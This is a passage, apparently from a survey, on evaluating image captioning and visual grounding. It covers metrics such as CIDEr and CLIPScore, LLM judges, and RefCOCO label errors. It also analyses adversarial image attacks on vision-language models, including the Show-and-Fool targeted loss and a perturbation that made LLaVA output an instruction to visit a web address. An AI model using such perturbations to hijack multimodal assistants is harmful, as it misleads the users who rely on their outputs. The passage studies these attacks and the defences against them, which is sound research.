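Here $l_C$ is the candidate's length and $l_S$ the length of the closest reference. The factor $b$ stops a model from scoring well by writing only a few safe words. Both candidates and the first reference have 11 words, so $b$ is 1.

| | Right, reworded | One wrong noun |
|---|---|---|
| Single words matched | 3 of 11 | 10 of 11 |
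| Two-word runs | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Three-word runs | 0 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Four-word runs | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| BLEU-4 | 0 | 0.70 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.25 | 0.91 |
| CIDEr, single words only | 0.09 | 0.49 |

BLEU-4 is normally computed over a whole test set, with the counts added up before the multiplication. One caption like the reworded one therefore contributes almost nothing to the score, but doesn't reduce it to zero.

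ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that two sentences share in the same order, with gaps allowed. The score combines the fraction of the candidate and the fraction of the reference that this sequence covers. The caption with the horse shares ten words with the first reference, while the reworded caption and the second reference share only "with", "her" and "the".

METEOR matches words between the two sentences, including synonyms, paraphrases and words with the same stem. It lowers the score if the matching words are scattered. The reworded caption gets some extra credit because "playing" matches "plays".

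CIDEr was designed for captions. Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *CIDEr*, wanted to measure how close a sentence is to what most people would write. Each n-gram $k$ in a sentence $s$ gets a weight

$$g_k(s)=\text{tf}_k(s)\,\log\frac{|I|}{d_k}$$

where $\text{tf}_k(s)$ is its share of the sentence's n-grams, $|I|$ is the number of images in the dataset, and $d_k$ is the number of images with $k$ in their references. "A" occurs for nearly every image, so its weight is close to zero, while a word that occurs for one image in a hundred counts heavily. For $m$ references $s_1,\dots,s_m$, the score is the average cosine similarity of these weights:

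$$\text{CIDEr}_n(c,S)=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{g^n(c)\cdot g^n(s_j)}{\|g^n(c)\|\,\|g^n(s_j)\|}$$

The final CIDEr score averages the results for $n$ from 1 to 4. For the figures in the table, we assume that words such as "a", "for" and "her" have zero weight and all others have equal weight. The caption with the horse then shares four of its five content words with the first reference (a cosine of 0.80) and only "woman" with the second (0.18), for an average of 0.49. CIDEr first reduces words to their stems, so the reworded caption shares "play" with the second reference (0.18). It shares nothing with the first, so its average is 0.09.

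*SPICE* (Anderson, Fernando and colleagues, 2016) compares the facts in captions instead of their n-grams (runs of words). It gives the example of two captions, one about a girl standing on top of a tennis court and the other about a giraffe standing on top of a green field. They share the five words "standing on top of a", which raises the score of any measure based on n-grams. In SPICE, a parser turns each caption into objects (dog), attributes (red coat) and relations (woman throws ball), and the facts from all the references are pooled. The score is $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is the share of the candidate's facts found in the pool and $R$ is the share of the pool found in the candidate. Synonyms match, but a relation with one wrong part gets no credit.

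Even SPICE would probably score the horse caption higher in this example. Its "woman", "ball", "beach" and the act of throwing all match the references, while "lady", "pet" and "water" in the reworded caption are not strict synonyms of anything in them. With "dog" in place of "horse", the horse caption would be identical to the first reference and its BLEU-4 would be 1. The wrong noun therefore lowers BLEU-4 by 0.30, while the rewording lowers it to 0.

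### Why CIDEr can exceed 100

The formula above can't give more than 1. COCO's evaluation server uses a variant, CIDEr-D, which papers usually just call CIDEr:

$$\text{CIDEr-D}_n(c,S)=\frac{10}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}e^{-\frac{(l(c)-l(s_j))^2}{2\cdot 6^2}}\;\frac{\min(g^n(c),g^n(s_j))\cdot g^n(s_j)}{\|g^n(c)\|\,\|g^n(s_j)\|}$$

Vedantam and colleagues added the factor of 10 to bring the scores closer to those of other metrics. The maximum is therefore 10, or 1,000 in papers that multiply scores by 100, as most do. On that scale, a score of 100 means that the average overlap with the references, after penalties, is a tenth of a perfect match.

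The other changes make the metric harder to game. CIDEr-D doesn't reduce words to their stems, so a word in the wrong form no longer counts as a match, and the reworded caption would score 0 on single words. A model could raise its CIDEr by repeating high-confidence words in a long sentence. To prevent this, the exponential lowers the score when the candidate's length $l(c)$ differs from a reference's, and the minimum stops extra repeats of an n-gram from raising the score.

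Human captions don't score especially high. When Chen and colleagues collected an extra caption for each test image and scored it against the image's five other captions, CIDEr-D was 0.854 (85.4 as papers print it) and BLEU-4 was 0.217. With 40 references per image, BLEU-4 rose to 0.471, because an n-gram needs to occur in only one reference to count. CIDEr-D, which averages over the references, rose only to 0.910.

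UpDown, a 2018 captioning model trained on COCO, scores 116.2 on CIDEr and 37.2 on BLEU-4, well above the scores of the human captions. It has learned the phrases COCO's annotators use most, whereas each person chooses their own words and details. A higher score therefore doesn't show that a model describes pictures better than people do.

### Why a chat model can score low

Multimodal chat models usually describe a photograph in several sentences, and CIDEr-D's length penalty is severe. A candidate keeps 71 per cent of its overlap score if it is five words longer than a reference, 25 per cent if it is ten words longer, and 0.4 per cent if it is 20 words longer. Against ten-word references, a 30-word description can't score above 4, however accurate it is, while UpDown scores 116 on the same scale.

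Telling the model to write one short sentence removes most of that penalty, but its wording still differs from the human captions. For example, "A woman in a red coat plays fetch at the shore" is a good caption that shares few phrases with the usual COCO sentence. A model fine-tuned on COCO captions, as BLIP was, therefore has an advantage unrelated to recognizing what is in the picture.

### NoCaps: objects missing from COCO's captions

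COCO's annotators labelled 80 kinds of object, so a model can do well on its test set without recognizing an accordion or a dolphin. *nocaps* (Agrawal, Desai and colleagues, 2018) tests captioning of such objects, using 15,100 pictures from Open Images, a large object detection dataset. Nearly 400 of the object classes in these pictures are rare in or absent from COCO's captions. Each picture has ten reference captions and an eleventh that serves as the human baseline. In a pilot study, a worker called a red panda a "brown rodent", so the researchers showed annotators a list of the objects in each picture.

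The pictures fall into three groups: in-domain (only objects familiar from COCO captions), out-of-domain (only unfamiliar ones) and near-domain (both). The CIDEr scores on the validation sets were:

| | COCO | NoCaps in-domain | Near-domain | Out-of-domain | NoCaps overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDown | 116.2 | 78.1 | 57.7 | 31.3 | 55.3 |
| UpDown with detected objects | 95.4 | 79.3 | 73.8 | 71.7 | 74.3 |
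| Human captions | 85.4 | 84.4 | 85.0 | 95.7 | 87.1 |

Agrawal and colleagues warn against comparing scores between COCO and NoCaps, because the number of references and the word statistics differ. The gap between a model's score and the human captions' score is a better guide. UpDown scores 31 points above the human captions on COCO and 32 points below them on NoCaps. The human score for COCO is from its test set.

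The version in the second row uses an object detector to name things in the picture, and beam search has to include some of those names in the caption. It also uses a pretrained language model for rare words. For a photograph of a dolphin's fin, plain UpDown generated "A bird on the ocean in the ocean", while the version with detected objects generated a caption about a dolphin swimming. For a man holding a shotgun, though, it generated "a baseball rifle". These changes raised the NoCaps score by 19 points and lowered the COCO score by 21, so the model would have seemed worse if judged by COCO CIDEr alone.

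Humans apparently no longer lead on NoCaps. *Paraphrasing Is All You Need for Novel Object Captioning* (2022) cites a paper on a method called VIVO that, according to the paper's title, surpasses human performance on this task. The original NoCaps rules allow no human-written training captions except COCO's, and models that use more have a separate leaderboard. A model pretrained on hundreds of millions of web captions has almost certainly seen dolphins described, so NoCaps tests it on a wider range of objects than COCO does, but not on new ones.

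### CLIPScore: comparing the caption with the picture

Someone judging a caption would normally look at the picture, and none of the metrics so far do anything equivalent. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, proposed using CLIP's similarity between the image embedding $v$ and the caption embedding $c$:

$$\text{CLIPScore}(c,v)=2.5\,\max(\cos(c,v),0)$$

Most of the image-caption cosines observed for CLIPScore lay between 0 and 0.4, so the metric multiplies them by 2.5 to stretch the range to about 0 to 1. CLIPScore needs no reference captions, and rewording a caption lowers its score only slightly as long as CLIP gives the new wording a similar embedding. A variant, RefCLIPScore, combines CLIPScore with the caption's similarity to the closest reference.

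But CLIPScore also has CLIP's weaknesses. *An Examination of the Robustness of Reference-Free Image Captioning Evaluation Metrics* (Ahmadi and Agrawal, 2023) used questions about photographs that ALBEF had answered wrongly. For each question, it turned ALBEF's answer and the correct one into two caption-like sentences that differed only slightly. CLIPScore failed to rank the correct sentence first for 46.3 per cent of the 38,383 pairs, barely better than guessing. People failed on 15.4 per cent of a sample of 2,000 pairs.

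CLIPScore does much better when the error is a wrong object. The FOIL dataset changes one noun in a true COCO caption, such as "bicycle" to "motorcycle", and CLIPScore rated the true caption higher 87.2 per cent of the time. Results by question type from Ahmadi and Agrawal show a similar pattern. Sentences that named the right sport scored clearly higher on average than those that named a wrong one, but sentences with a wrong number scored slightly higher than those with the right one. Ahmadi and Agrawal also found that CLIPScore handles negation poorly and that its scores depend on the number and size of the image's objects that a caption mentions.

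CLIPScore is also a poor choice for captions that depend on outside knowledge. For news photographs, Hessel and colleagues compared metrics with people's choices between two machine captions. METEOR matched those choices 93 per cent of the time and CLIPScore 65 per cent, because the image alone may not contain the facts in the caption. A picture of a room, for example, doesn't show whose house it is.

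### Agreement with human judgment

Vedantam and colleagues tested CIDEr on 4,000 pairs of captions by asking people which caption was more similar to a reference. With 48 references per image, the caption people chose also had the higher CIDEr score 84 per cent of the time. The raters never saw the images, so the study shows that CIDEr measures similarity to other captions rather than how accurately a caption describes the image.

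In later studies, raters did look at the pictures. The table combines results from three tests:

| Metric | Flickr8K, single captions | COCO 2015, whole systems | FOIL, one wrong noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 82.6% |
| ROUGE-L | 0.32 | 0.15 | 79.3% |
| METEOR | 0.42 | 0.53 | 85.4% |
| CIDEr | 0.44 | 0.43 | 90.6% |
| SPICE | 0.45 | 0.88 | 86.1% |
| CLIPScore | 0.51 | 0.59 (12 systems) | 87.2% |

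For Flickr8K, experts graded captions from 1 to 4, and Hessel and colleagues measured how well each metric's ranking matched the grades (Kendall's τ). Anderson and colleagues put the agreement between the experts themselves at 0.73, and every metric falls well short of that. CLIPScore's lead may be specific to this dataset, because the captions were human sentences that a retrieval system had paired with pictures. The experts were therefore mainly judging whether a sentence belonged to its picture at all, which is what CLIP learns in training.

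The COCO column comes from Anderson and colleagues, except for CLIPScore's figure. For 15 competition entries and a set of human captions, they correlated each metric's scores with the share of captions that people judged at least as good as a human one. SPICE's correlation of 0.88 is high but rests on only 16 points. Only SPICE ranked the human captions first; METEOR ranked them fourth and CIDEr seventh. That one point probably accounts for much of the difference between the metrics' correlations. On single captions, SPICE is hardly better than CIDEr. CLIPScore's 0.59 comes from Hessel and colleagues, who used a rank correlation and only 12 systems, so it isn't directly comparable with the other figures.

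In the FOIL results from Hessel and colleagues, which use four references per image, even BLEU-4 usually scored the true caption higher. The two captions in each FOIL pair differ only in the noun, so word overlap can detect the wrong one. Word overlap becomes unreliable when a wrong caption is compared with a correct one that is worded differently, as in the example with the horse.

### Long descriptions, and language models as judges

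Cheng, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CapArena*, call COCO's ten-word captions outdated for current models and say that only a few papers still use them. They compared detailed descriptions written by 14 chat models and by people. In 6,522 comparisons, graduate students saw a picture with two descriptions and chose the better one or called a tie. The team had first tried having annotators grade each description from 1 to 5, but the annotators agreed too little because most descriptions covered the main content.

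They then checked how often each metric's choice matched the annotators' choice. They also compared its ranking of the models with the human ranking, using Spearman's correlation (1 means the same order and −1 the reverse).

| Judge | Same choice | Ranking of models |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 32.5% | −0.57 |
| CIDEr | 38.4% | −0.28 |
| SPICE | 41.7% | 0.28 |
| BLEU-4 | 47.4% | 0.42 |
| METEOR | 57.6% | 0.79 |
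| The longer description wins | 58.5% | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o | 62.8% | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o with a human description | 62.7% | 0.94 |
| A second annotator | 68.3% | – |

CLIPScore and CIDEr tend to rank the better models lower. Cheng and colleagues attribute CIDEr's failure to the many ways of wording a long description. A difference in length doesn't explain it, because the references were long descriptions too. Picking the longer text matched the annotators' choices more often than any of the older metrics did, although the annotators were told to ignore length.

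GPT-4o, a chat model from OpenAI, did better than any of these metrics when given the picture, both descriptions and instructions like the annotators'. Its errors also favoured particular models less, as its win rate for a model differed from the human one by 4.4 points on average, compared with 8.2 for METEOR. Cheng and colleagues therefore built CapArena-Auto, an automatic test in which GPT-4o compares a model's descriptions of 600 pictures with those of three baseline models. A run costs about 4 dollars, and the ranking has a correlation of 0.94 with the human one.

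That correlation is less reassuring for a comparison of two similar models, because the 14 models ranged from weak to very good, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. For the most closely matched models, GPT-4o agreed with the annotators only 56 per cent of the time, while a second annotator agreed 62 per cent of the time. GPT-4o was also one of the models compared and is one of the three baselines, so any preference for its own style would affect the results.

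In the annotators' February 2025 ranking, the best models, including GPT-4o, equalled or beat the human descriptions. Most open models were well behind, apart from InternVL2-26B. The models still made typical mistakes, such as misreading clocks and overlooking small but important details.

Developers now tend to evaluate captions in several ways. *RubiCap* (2026), which trains models to write detailed captions, uses win rates in CapArena, multiple-choice questions about the captions, blind rankings by a language model, and a study with human annotators. Its tables still include BLEU-4, METEOR and ROUGE-L, which are apparently the metrics it says it includes for completeness despite their weak correlation with human judgment.

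Evidence about how well caption metrics work is still limited. *Rigel* (2026) notes that most benchmarks for testing these metrics contain mainly short captions, and that many have people judge only one aspect of quality. *VELA* (2025) also finds few datasets with human judgments of long captions. One dataset it describes, MMHE, covers correctness, completeness, clarity, fluency and conciseness, but its 4,500 judgments are for only 100 images.

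## Attacks measured on image captioning

Captioning metrics give a sentence a score instead of marking it right or wrong, so attacks on captioning have no natural success rate. After an attack, a model might caption the beach photograph "a woman standing on a beach with a dog", which leaves out the throw, or "a man riding a horse on a beach", which is wrong. The metrics set no score below which either caption counts as a failure. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples*, considered treating each different caption as a separate class, as in image classification, but that would produce an enormous number of classes, many with the same meaning. Attack studies therefore usually report each metric's average before and after the attack.

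### Retrieval attacks and BLIP's captions

Lu and colleagues tested whether images altered to disrupt retrieval also disrupt captioning. They ran SGA on ALBEF with its usual retrieval objective and had BLIP caption the altered COCO images. The attack therefore had to transfer to another model and another task. With an image budget of 2/255, the scores were:

| Metric | Clean | Co-Attack | SGA | Relative drop under SGA |
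|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 39.7 | 37.4 | 34.8 | 12% |
| METEOR | 31.0 | 29.8 | 28.4 | 8% |
| ROUGE-L | 60.0 | 58.4 | 56.3 | 6% |
| CIDEr | 133.3 | 125.5 | 116.0 | 13% |
| SPICE | 23.8 | 22.8 | 21.4 | 10% |

Lu and colleagues report that SGA outperforms Co-Attack by up to 2.6 per cent on BLEU and 9.5 per cent on CIDEr. These figures are differences in points, and the CIDEr difference is larger mainly because CIDEr scores are higher. The differences are 7.0 per cent of the BLEU score under Co-Attack and 7.6 per cent of the CIDEr score.

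BLIP's captions still score well under SGA, with a CIDEr of 116.0. That is about what the 2018 model UpDown gets on unaltered COCO images, and far above the 85.4 that human captions get.

SGA also used the image's captions, which an outside attacker might not have. In COCO, these are presumably the same captions later used as references for scoring BLIP. An attacker with only the image would first need to write captions for it.

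### What a lower average can mean

CIDEr is an average over images, so very different changes can lower it by the same amount. Every caption might lose 13 per cent of its score, perhaps because BLIP leaves out a colour or chooses a less common phrase, or 13 per cent of the captions, about 650 of COCO's 5,000 test images, might drop to zero while the others stay the same. A blind person who relies on captions would hardly notice the first change, but the second would give them a useless description of about one picture in eight.

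Part of the fall may come from correct captions with unusual wording, which these metrics also penalize. The other metrics in the table are also inconclusive. ROUGE-L fell by only 6 per cent, but even a completely wrong caption keeps some of its score because it shares words such as "a" and "on" with the references. The drop in SPICE suggests that some of the facts in the captions changed, though SPICE also misses many correct rewordings.

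Researchers could show which kind of change occurred by publishing the distribution of scores for individual images and a random sample of captions from before and after the attack.

### Later attacks and larger budgets

Later studies report CIDEr falls on COCO of between 13 and 99 per cent, with different budgets and different access to the model:

| Attack | Computed on | Captions by | Image budget | CIDEr, clean | CIDEr, attacked | Relative drop |
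|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGA | ALBEF | BLIP | 2/255 | 133.3 | 116.0 | 13% |
| ETU | CLIP | BLIP | 12/255 | 131.4 | 114.8 | 13% |
| MAA | CLIP | BLIP | 4/255 | 131.4 | 107.5 | 18% |
| MAA | ALBEF | BLIP | 4/255 | 131.4 | 84.0 | 36% |
| VLATTACK | pretrained OFA | fine-tuned OFA | 16/255 | 145.4 | 2.2 | 99% |

ETU's shared pattern, which Zhang and colleagues learned on Flickr30K, affects BLIP about as much as SGA does, but uses six times the budget. When the same team later compared attacks at a standard budget of 4/255, ETU lowered BLIP's CIDEr by only 1.2 points.

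That comparison was for MAA, the team's next attack, which enlarges the image and passes overlapping crops of it through the surrogate. It then pushes the crops' features away from those of the original image at many layers of the network. With ALBEF as the surrogate, MAA lowers BLIP's CIDEr to 84.0, about the same as the score of human captions on COCO. People describing pictures correctly in their own words and a model under attack can both score about 85, so CIDEr alone doesn't show how many captions are wrong.

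Two results in Zhang and colleagues' table for MAA look doubtful. With ALBEF as the surrogate, SGA lowers BLIP's CIDEr only to 129.0, while Co-Attack lowers it to 112.7. Lu and colleagues found SGA the stronger attack, and with half the image budget. SGA is also far ahead of Co-Attack in MAA's retrieval tables, at 64.17 per cent compared with 28.13 from ALBEF to TCL. A mistake in the captioning run or the table therefore seems more likely than a real reversal. The other doubtful result is ETU's CIDEr with ALBEF as the surrogate, given as 128.57 with a BLEU-4 of 34.70. Other attacks that lower BLIP's BLEU-4 to between 34 and 35 leave its CIDEr between 112 and 116.

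VLATTACK had a much larger effect, reducing OFA's captioning score from 145.4 to 2.2. OFA handles captioning and several other tasks by generating a sequence of words or other symbols. As in their other tests, Yin and colleagues computed the changes on the public pretrained version. They took the clean score from OFA's original paper instead of running the test themselves, but this hardly matters given the size of the fall.

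Because CIDEr can't be negative, an average of 2.16 means that at most 4.3 per cent of the captions can score 50 or more (2.16 divided by 50). The examples that Yin and colleagues show are consistent with such low scores. The model described a person when given a picture of a horse, and some other captions contained garbled characters and broke off.

Yin and colleagues give success rates for tasks with a right answer, such as entailment, but for captioning they report only the metrics. Comparing their captioning result with the MAA study's result for the same method, VLATTACK, helps show how much budget and access matter. In the MAA study, attacks computed on ALBEF left BLIP with a CIDEr of 114.1.

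### Targeted captions

An attack that aims for a particular caption can be scored by its success rate, because the model either produces that caption or doesn't. Chen and colleagues introduced one such attack, Show-and-Fool, and tested it on Show-and-Tell, an early neural captioning model. In one example, the attack made the model caption a photograph of a stop sign as "A brown teddy bear laying on top of a bed".

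They had full access to the model and looked for a change $\delta$ to the image $I$ that minimises

$$c\cdot\text{loss}(I+\delta)+\|\delta\|_2^2$$

The second term keeps the change small, and $c$ sets how much the target caption matters in comparison. For a target caption with words $S_t$, the loss is

$$\text{loss}=\sum_t\max\Big(-\kappa,\ \max_{k\ne S_t}z_t^{(k)}-z_t^{(S_t)}\Big)$$

Here $z_t^{(k)}$ is the model's score for word $k$ at position $t$, given the earlier words of the target. The difference is negative when the target word has the highest score. Once the target word leads by the margin $\kappa$, that position's term stops falling, so the attack concentrates on positions where another word is ahead or trails by less than $\kappa$. If the target word has the highest score at every position, a model that always picks the top word will output exactly the target caption.

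In a test on 1,000 COCO images, 95.8 per cent of the attacks succeeded. The search tried several values of $c$ for each image and allowed larger changes when smaller ones failed, so this is not the success rate for a fixed budget such as 2/255. The targets in the paper's examples were captions the model had written for other pictures, so the rate is weaker evidence of how well the attack works with sentences the model would be unlikely to produce for any picture.

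If only exact matches count as successes, an attack with the target "A woman brushing her teeth in a bathroom" fails when the model's caption differs only in ending with "in the bathroom", although the meaning is the same. Chen and colleagues therefore also score the generated caption against the target with BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR. BLEU-4 for this pair is 0.71. The target replaces the human references here, so a high score means a strong attack.

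A looser version of the attack only requires the caption to contain certain keywords, in any order. For each keyword, the loss uses the position where that word is closest to being the model's top choice. Two keywords can compete for the same position, such as "dog" and "cat" for the second word, so the attack ignores positions where another keyword is already the top choice. This version succeeded more often than the one that targets a whole caption.

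*Fooling Vision and Language Models Despite Localization and Attention Mechanism* (2017) attacked a model that finds regions in a picture and captions each one. In a small set of examples, most captions matched the attacker's target exactly or in meaning. The model still located the objects correctly. In one picture, it drew boxes around the plates but captioned them all "a window on a building". An attack can thus change how a model describes an object without affecting how well the model locates it, so a captioning score is a poor guide to grounding.

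### Scoring an attack on CLIP with CLIP

Word overlap works badly for the long descriptions that chat models write. To test attacks on these models, Zhang and colleagues measured the similarity between the CLIP text embeddings of two texts, a method they credit to a 2023 study by Zhao, Pang and others. For a targeted attack, one text can be the target sentence. Zhang and colleagues' attacks were untargeted, so they compared a model's description of the altered picture with its descriptions of the original.

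The attacks were also computed on CLIP, which raises a concern about circularity. The problem would be serious with CLIPScore, which uses CLIP to compare a caption with the picture. An attack on CLIP moves the altered picture's embedding away from those of correct captions, so even a perfect caption could get a low CLIPScore. A wrong caption could get a high one if the attack moved the picture's embedding closer to that caption's. Scoring captions against the original picture avoids this.

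Comparing two texts is safer because the scorer never processes the altered picture. But the attack used CLIP's text encoder to decide how to change the picture, so it might still affect that encoder's scores more than others. Zhang and colleagues' results can be used to check this because they scored the descriptions with five CLIP text encoders, including the attacked model's. For descriptions by the chat model MiniGPT-4, MAA's score was 0.019 lower than Co-Attack's with the attacked model's encoder, and between 0.015 and 0.021 lower with the other four. Using the attacked model as a scorer therefore did not appear to favour MAA. However, all five scorers are versions of CLIP, so an unrelated text encoder would be a more independent check.

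The lack of an upper reference point for the scores is a bigger problem. Averaged over the five encoders, MAA scored 0.793 and Co-Attack 0.811, while randomly mismatched descriptions scored 0.406. Chat models word their answers differently each time, so two descriptions of the same unaltered picture would also score below 1. If that score were about 0.82, the attacks would have had almost no effect. Zhang and colleagues don't report it, but they acknowledge that the attacks had little effect on the chat models.

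### Encoders trained to resist attacks

An attack with full access to the captioning model needs only a small budget to ruin the captions. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) attacked LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo, two chat models that use CLIP as their image encoder. With a budget of 2/255, the attack lowered LLaVA's CIDEr on COCO from 115.5 to 4.0. SGA had the same budget but lowered BLIP's score by only 13 per cent, because its perturbations were computed on another model and for another task.

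Schlarmann and colleagues then replaced CLIP with encoders trained to resist attacks, leaving the rest of each chat model unchanged. One of these encoders, TeCoA, comes from earlier work that trained CLIP to classify altered ImageNet pictures correctly. This training can distort the embeddings of pictures outside ImageNet's categories. It also controls only the direction of an embedding, although chat models use its length too.

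Their own method, FARE, needs no labels. For each training image $x$, it minimises

$$\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \|\phi(z)-\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\|_2^2$$

Here $\phi_{\text{Org}}$ is the original CLIP encoder and $\phi$ is the new one. Training repeatedly searches for the altered image $z$ whose embedding $\phi(z)$ is furthest from $\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)$, then reduces that distance. Because the new encoder's embeddings stay close to CLIP's, the language model can use them without retraining.

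The table shows LLaVA's CIDEr on COCO with each encoder. The number after an encoder's name is its training budget, so FARE-4 was trained on changes of up to 4/255.

| Encoder | Clean | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 | Share of clean score kept at 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 3% |
| TeCoA-2 | 98.4 | 44.2 | 30.3 | 45% |
| FARE-2 | 109.9 | 53.6 | 31.0 | 49% |
| TeCoA-4 | 88.3 | 50.9 | 35.3 | 58% |
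| FARE-4 | 102.4 | 57.1 | 40.9 | 56% |

FARE-4 has the highest scores under attack, but it lowers LLaVA's score on clean images by 13 points. FARE-2 lowers that score by less than 6 points, and it lowers OpenFlamingo's clean score only from 79.7 to 79.1.

FARE-4 scores higher than TeCoA-4 both before and after the attack, so it is the better encoder to use. But the two keep almost the same share of their clean scores, at 56 and 58 per cent with a budget of 2/255 and 40 per cent each at 4/255. FARE-4's lead under attack therefore comes from preserving more of CLIP's original quality.

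The attack uses several of an image's reference captions as labels and tries to make the model less likely to generate them, so some of the fall in CIDEr may again come from different wording. To save computing time, it stops altering an image once the caption's score falls below a threshold, so a longer attack might lower the average further.

TeCoA relied on category names and overfitted, so FARE avoided the text encoder. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) continues this work with QT-AFT, which uses text again to train CLIP's image encoder.

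A good average score under untargeted attacks doesn't guarantee resistance to targeted ones. In one example from Schlarmann and colleagues, changing a photograph of a busy street by at most 4/255 made LLaVA with the original CLIP encoder output an instruction to visit a web address. With FARE-4, the caption still described a busy street with many people and cars. With TeCoA-4, the caption also omitted the address, but it described the picture as a black and white photo of a crowd. They report that only the encoders trained at 4/255 fully resisted such attacks, even though FARE-2 has a higher CIDEr than TeCoA-4 under untargeted attack at 2/255.

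## Visual grounding, and attacks measured on it

Visual grounding tests whether a model can locate the object that a phrase describes, which a correct caption doesn't show. The model must output a box around the object. Many papers call the phrase a referring expression and the task referring expression comprehension.

### Three sets of phrases

Most grounding scores come from RefCOCO, RefCOCO+ and RefCOCOg, three datasets from the mid-2010s that use COCO photographs. The phrases in RefCOCO and RefCOCO+ come from a two-player game. One player saw a photograph with an object marked and described the object in writing. The other saw the photograph without the mark and had to click on the object. Players had no reason to write more than their partner needed, so the phrases average only 3.6 words, such as "far left person" and "white shirt" in RefCOCO.

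RefCOCO+ players could not use words about location, so they had to describe what the object looked like, as in "plastic cup with just ice". For the beach photograph, they would need something like "sleeping dog" instead of the "dog on the right" that RefCOCO allowed. Crowd workers wrote the RefCOCOg descriptions without playing a game. These descriptions average 8.4 words, and one example is "a red and white checkered table with two wooden chairs".

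RefCOCO and RefCOCO+ each have a validation set (val) and two test sets. In testA, the pictures show several people and the phrases refer to people. In testB, the pictures show several objects of some other kind, such as dogs or cups. RefCOCOg has one validation set and one test set. In *Revisiting Referring Expression Comprehension Evaluation in the Era of Large Multimodal Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2024) count 21,373 phrases about 7,578 objects in the RefCOCO+ validation and test sets together.

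People are easier to locate than other objects, especially without location words. In *Adversarial Robustness for Visual Grounding of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Gao, Bai and colleagues (2024) tested MiniGPT-v2, a chat model that writes box coordinates as text. On RefCOCO, it located 89.39 per cent of the people in testA and 82.15 per cent of the objects in testB. On RefCOCO+, which excludes location words, the scores were 82.57 and 70.30, so the gap grew from 7 points to 12. This is probably because people differ in clothing and posture, while two cups on a table may differ only in position.

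### When a box counts as right

Intersection over union (IoU) measures how well the model's box $B$ fits the annotator's box $B^*$:

$$\text{IoU}(B,B^*)=\frac{\text{area}(B\cap B^*)}{\text{area}(B\cup B^*)}$$

Intersection over union (IoU) is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't overlap. The standard score, accuracy at 0.5, is the share of phrases for which the IoU is greater than 0.5.

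If the annotator's box around the sleeping dog is 200 pixels wide and 100 high, and the model's box is the same size but 60 pixels too far to the right, the boxes share 140 × 100 = 14,000 pixels and together cover 26,000. The IoU is 0.54, so the answer counts as correct. At 70 pixels too far, the boxes share 13,000 pixels and cover 27,000, so the IoU drops to 0.48 and the answer counts as wrong.

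Errors in both directions lower the IoU quickly. A box that is 40 pixels too far right and 20 too low, a fifth of the dog's box in width and height, has an IoU of 0.47. A box that contains the whole dog and an equal area of sand has an IoU of exactly 0.5, which narrowly fails.

### Choosing a box and writing one

ALBEF uses a heat map to rank candidate boxes from a separate detector, because it was not built to output boxes itself. Li and colleagues fine-tuned it on RefCOCO+ as they did for retrieval, with pictures and phrases but no boxes. The heat map comes from the attention weights in the fused encoder's third layer, which link words to patches of the picture. A method called Grad-CAM scales these weights by how strongly they affect the matching score.

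Chat models such as MiniGPT-v2 have no such list. During training they receive annotators' boxes as text and learn to write the coordinates themselves. The table compares accuracy on RefCOCO+, in per cent:

| Method | Trained on boxes for phrases | val | testA | testB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCL, an earlier method | no | 34.29 | 36.91 | 33.56 |
| ALBEF, heat map from the image encoder | no | 51.58 | 60.09 | 40.19 |
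| ALBEF, heat map from the fused encoder | no | 58.46 | 65.89 | 46.25 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | yes | 76.22 | 82.57 | 70.30 |

ALBEF's results are impressive for a model trained without labels showing which region a phrase refers to. But its score depends on both the heat map and the detector that proposes the boxes. The heat map may highlight the wrong dog, or it may highlight the right dog when the detector has proposed no box that fits it.

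By 2024, models trained on bounding boxes had little room to improve on the three RefCOCO benchmarks. In tests by Chen and colleagues on the combined validation and test sets, the chat model CogVLM-Grounding scored 92.44 per cent on RefCOCO, 88.55 on RefCOCO+ and 90.67 on RefCOCOg.

### Flawed labels

Some of the remaining errors come from the datasets. Chen and colleagues checked the validation and test sets by hand and found errors in 14 per cent of the labels in RefCOCO, 24 per cent in RefCOCO+ and 5 per cent in RefCOCOg. They counted typing errors (one phrase reads "right teddy bea"), phrases that don't fit the marked object, and badly drawn boxes. They then removed the flawed items and tested the models again:

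| Model | RefCOCO+, original | RefCOCO+, cleaned |
|---|---|---|
| CogVLM-Grounding | 88.55 | 91.43 |
| ONE-PEACE, fine-tuned | 88.14 | 90.79 |
| OFA-L, fine-tuned | 85.06 | 87.38 |
| Qwen-VL | 82.52 | 85.60 |
| OFA-L | 77.56 | 80.50 |

A gain of three points is small for a dataset with errors in a quarter of its labels. The two scores and the number of removed items imply that CogVLM-Grounding got about 80 per cent of the flawed items right. Most of the flaws must therefore be mild, such as a misspelt word that still leaves it clear which object is meant. Errors are rarer in RefCOCOg, but the same calculation gives 56 per cent there, so they are more serious.

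The flaws account for a larger share of a model's errors when its score is close to the maximum. About 43 per cent of CogVLM-Grounding's misses on RefCOCO+ were on flawed items. But the five models rank in the same order before and after cleaning on all three datasets.

### What Ref-L4 adds

Chen and colleagues also built a harder test, Ref-L4, with 45,341 descriptions of 18,653 objects. Its pictures come from the cleaned RefCOCO datasets and Objects365, an object detection dataset whose pictures are larger and more crowded. Ref-L4 covers 365 kinds of object, compared with at most 78 in the older datasets, and its descriptions average 24.2 words.

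GPT-4V, an OpenAI chat model from 2023, wrote the descriptions from pictures in which the object was circled in red, and people corrected them. GPT-4 then reworded the descriptions, and people checked the new versions too.

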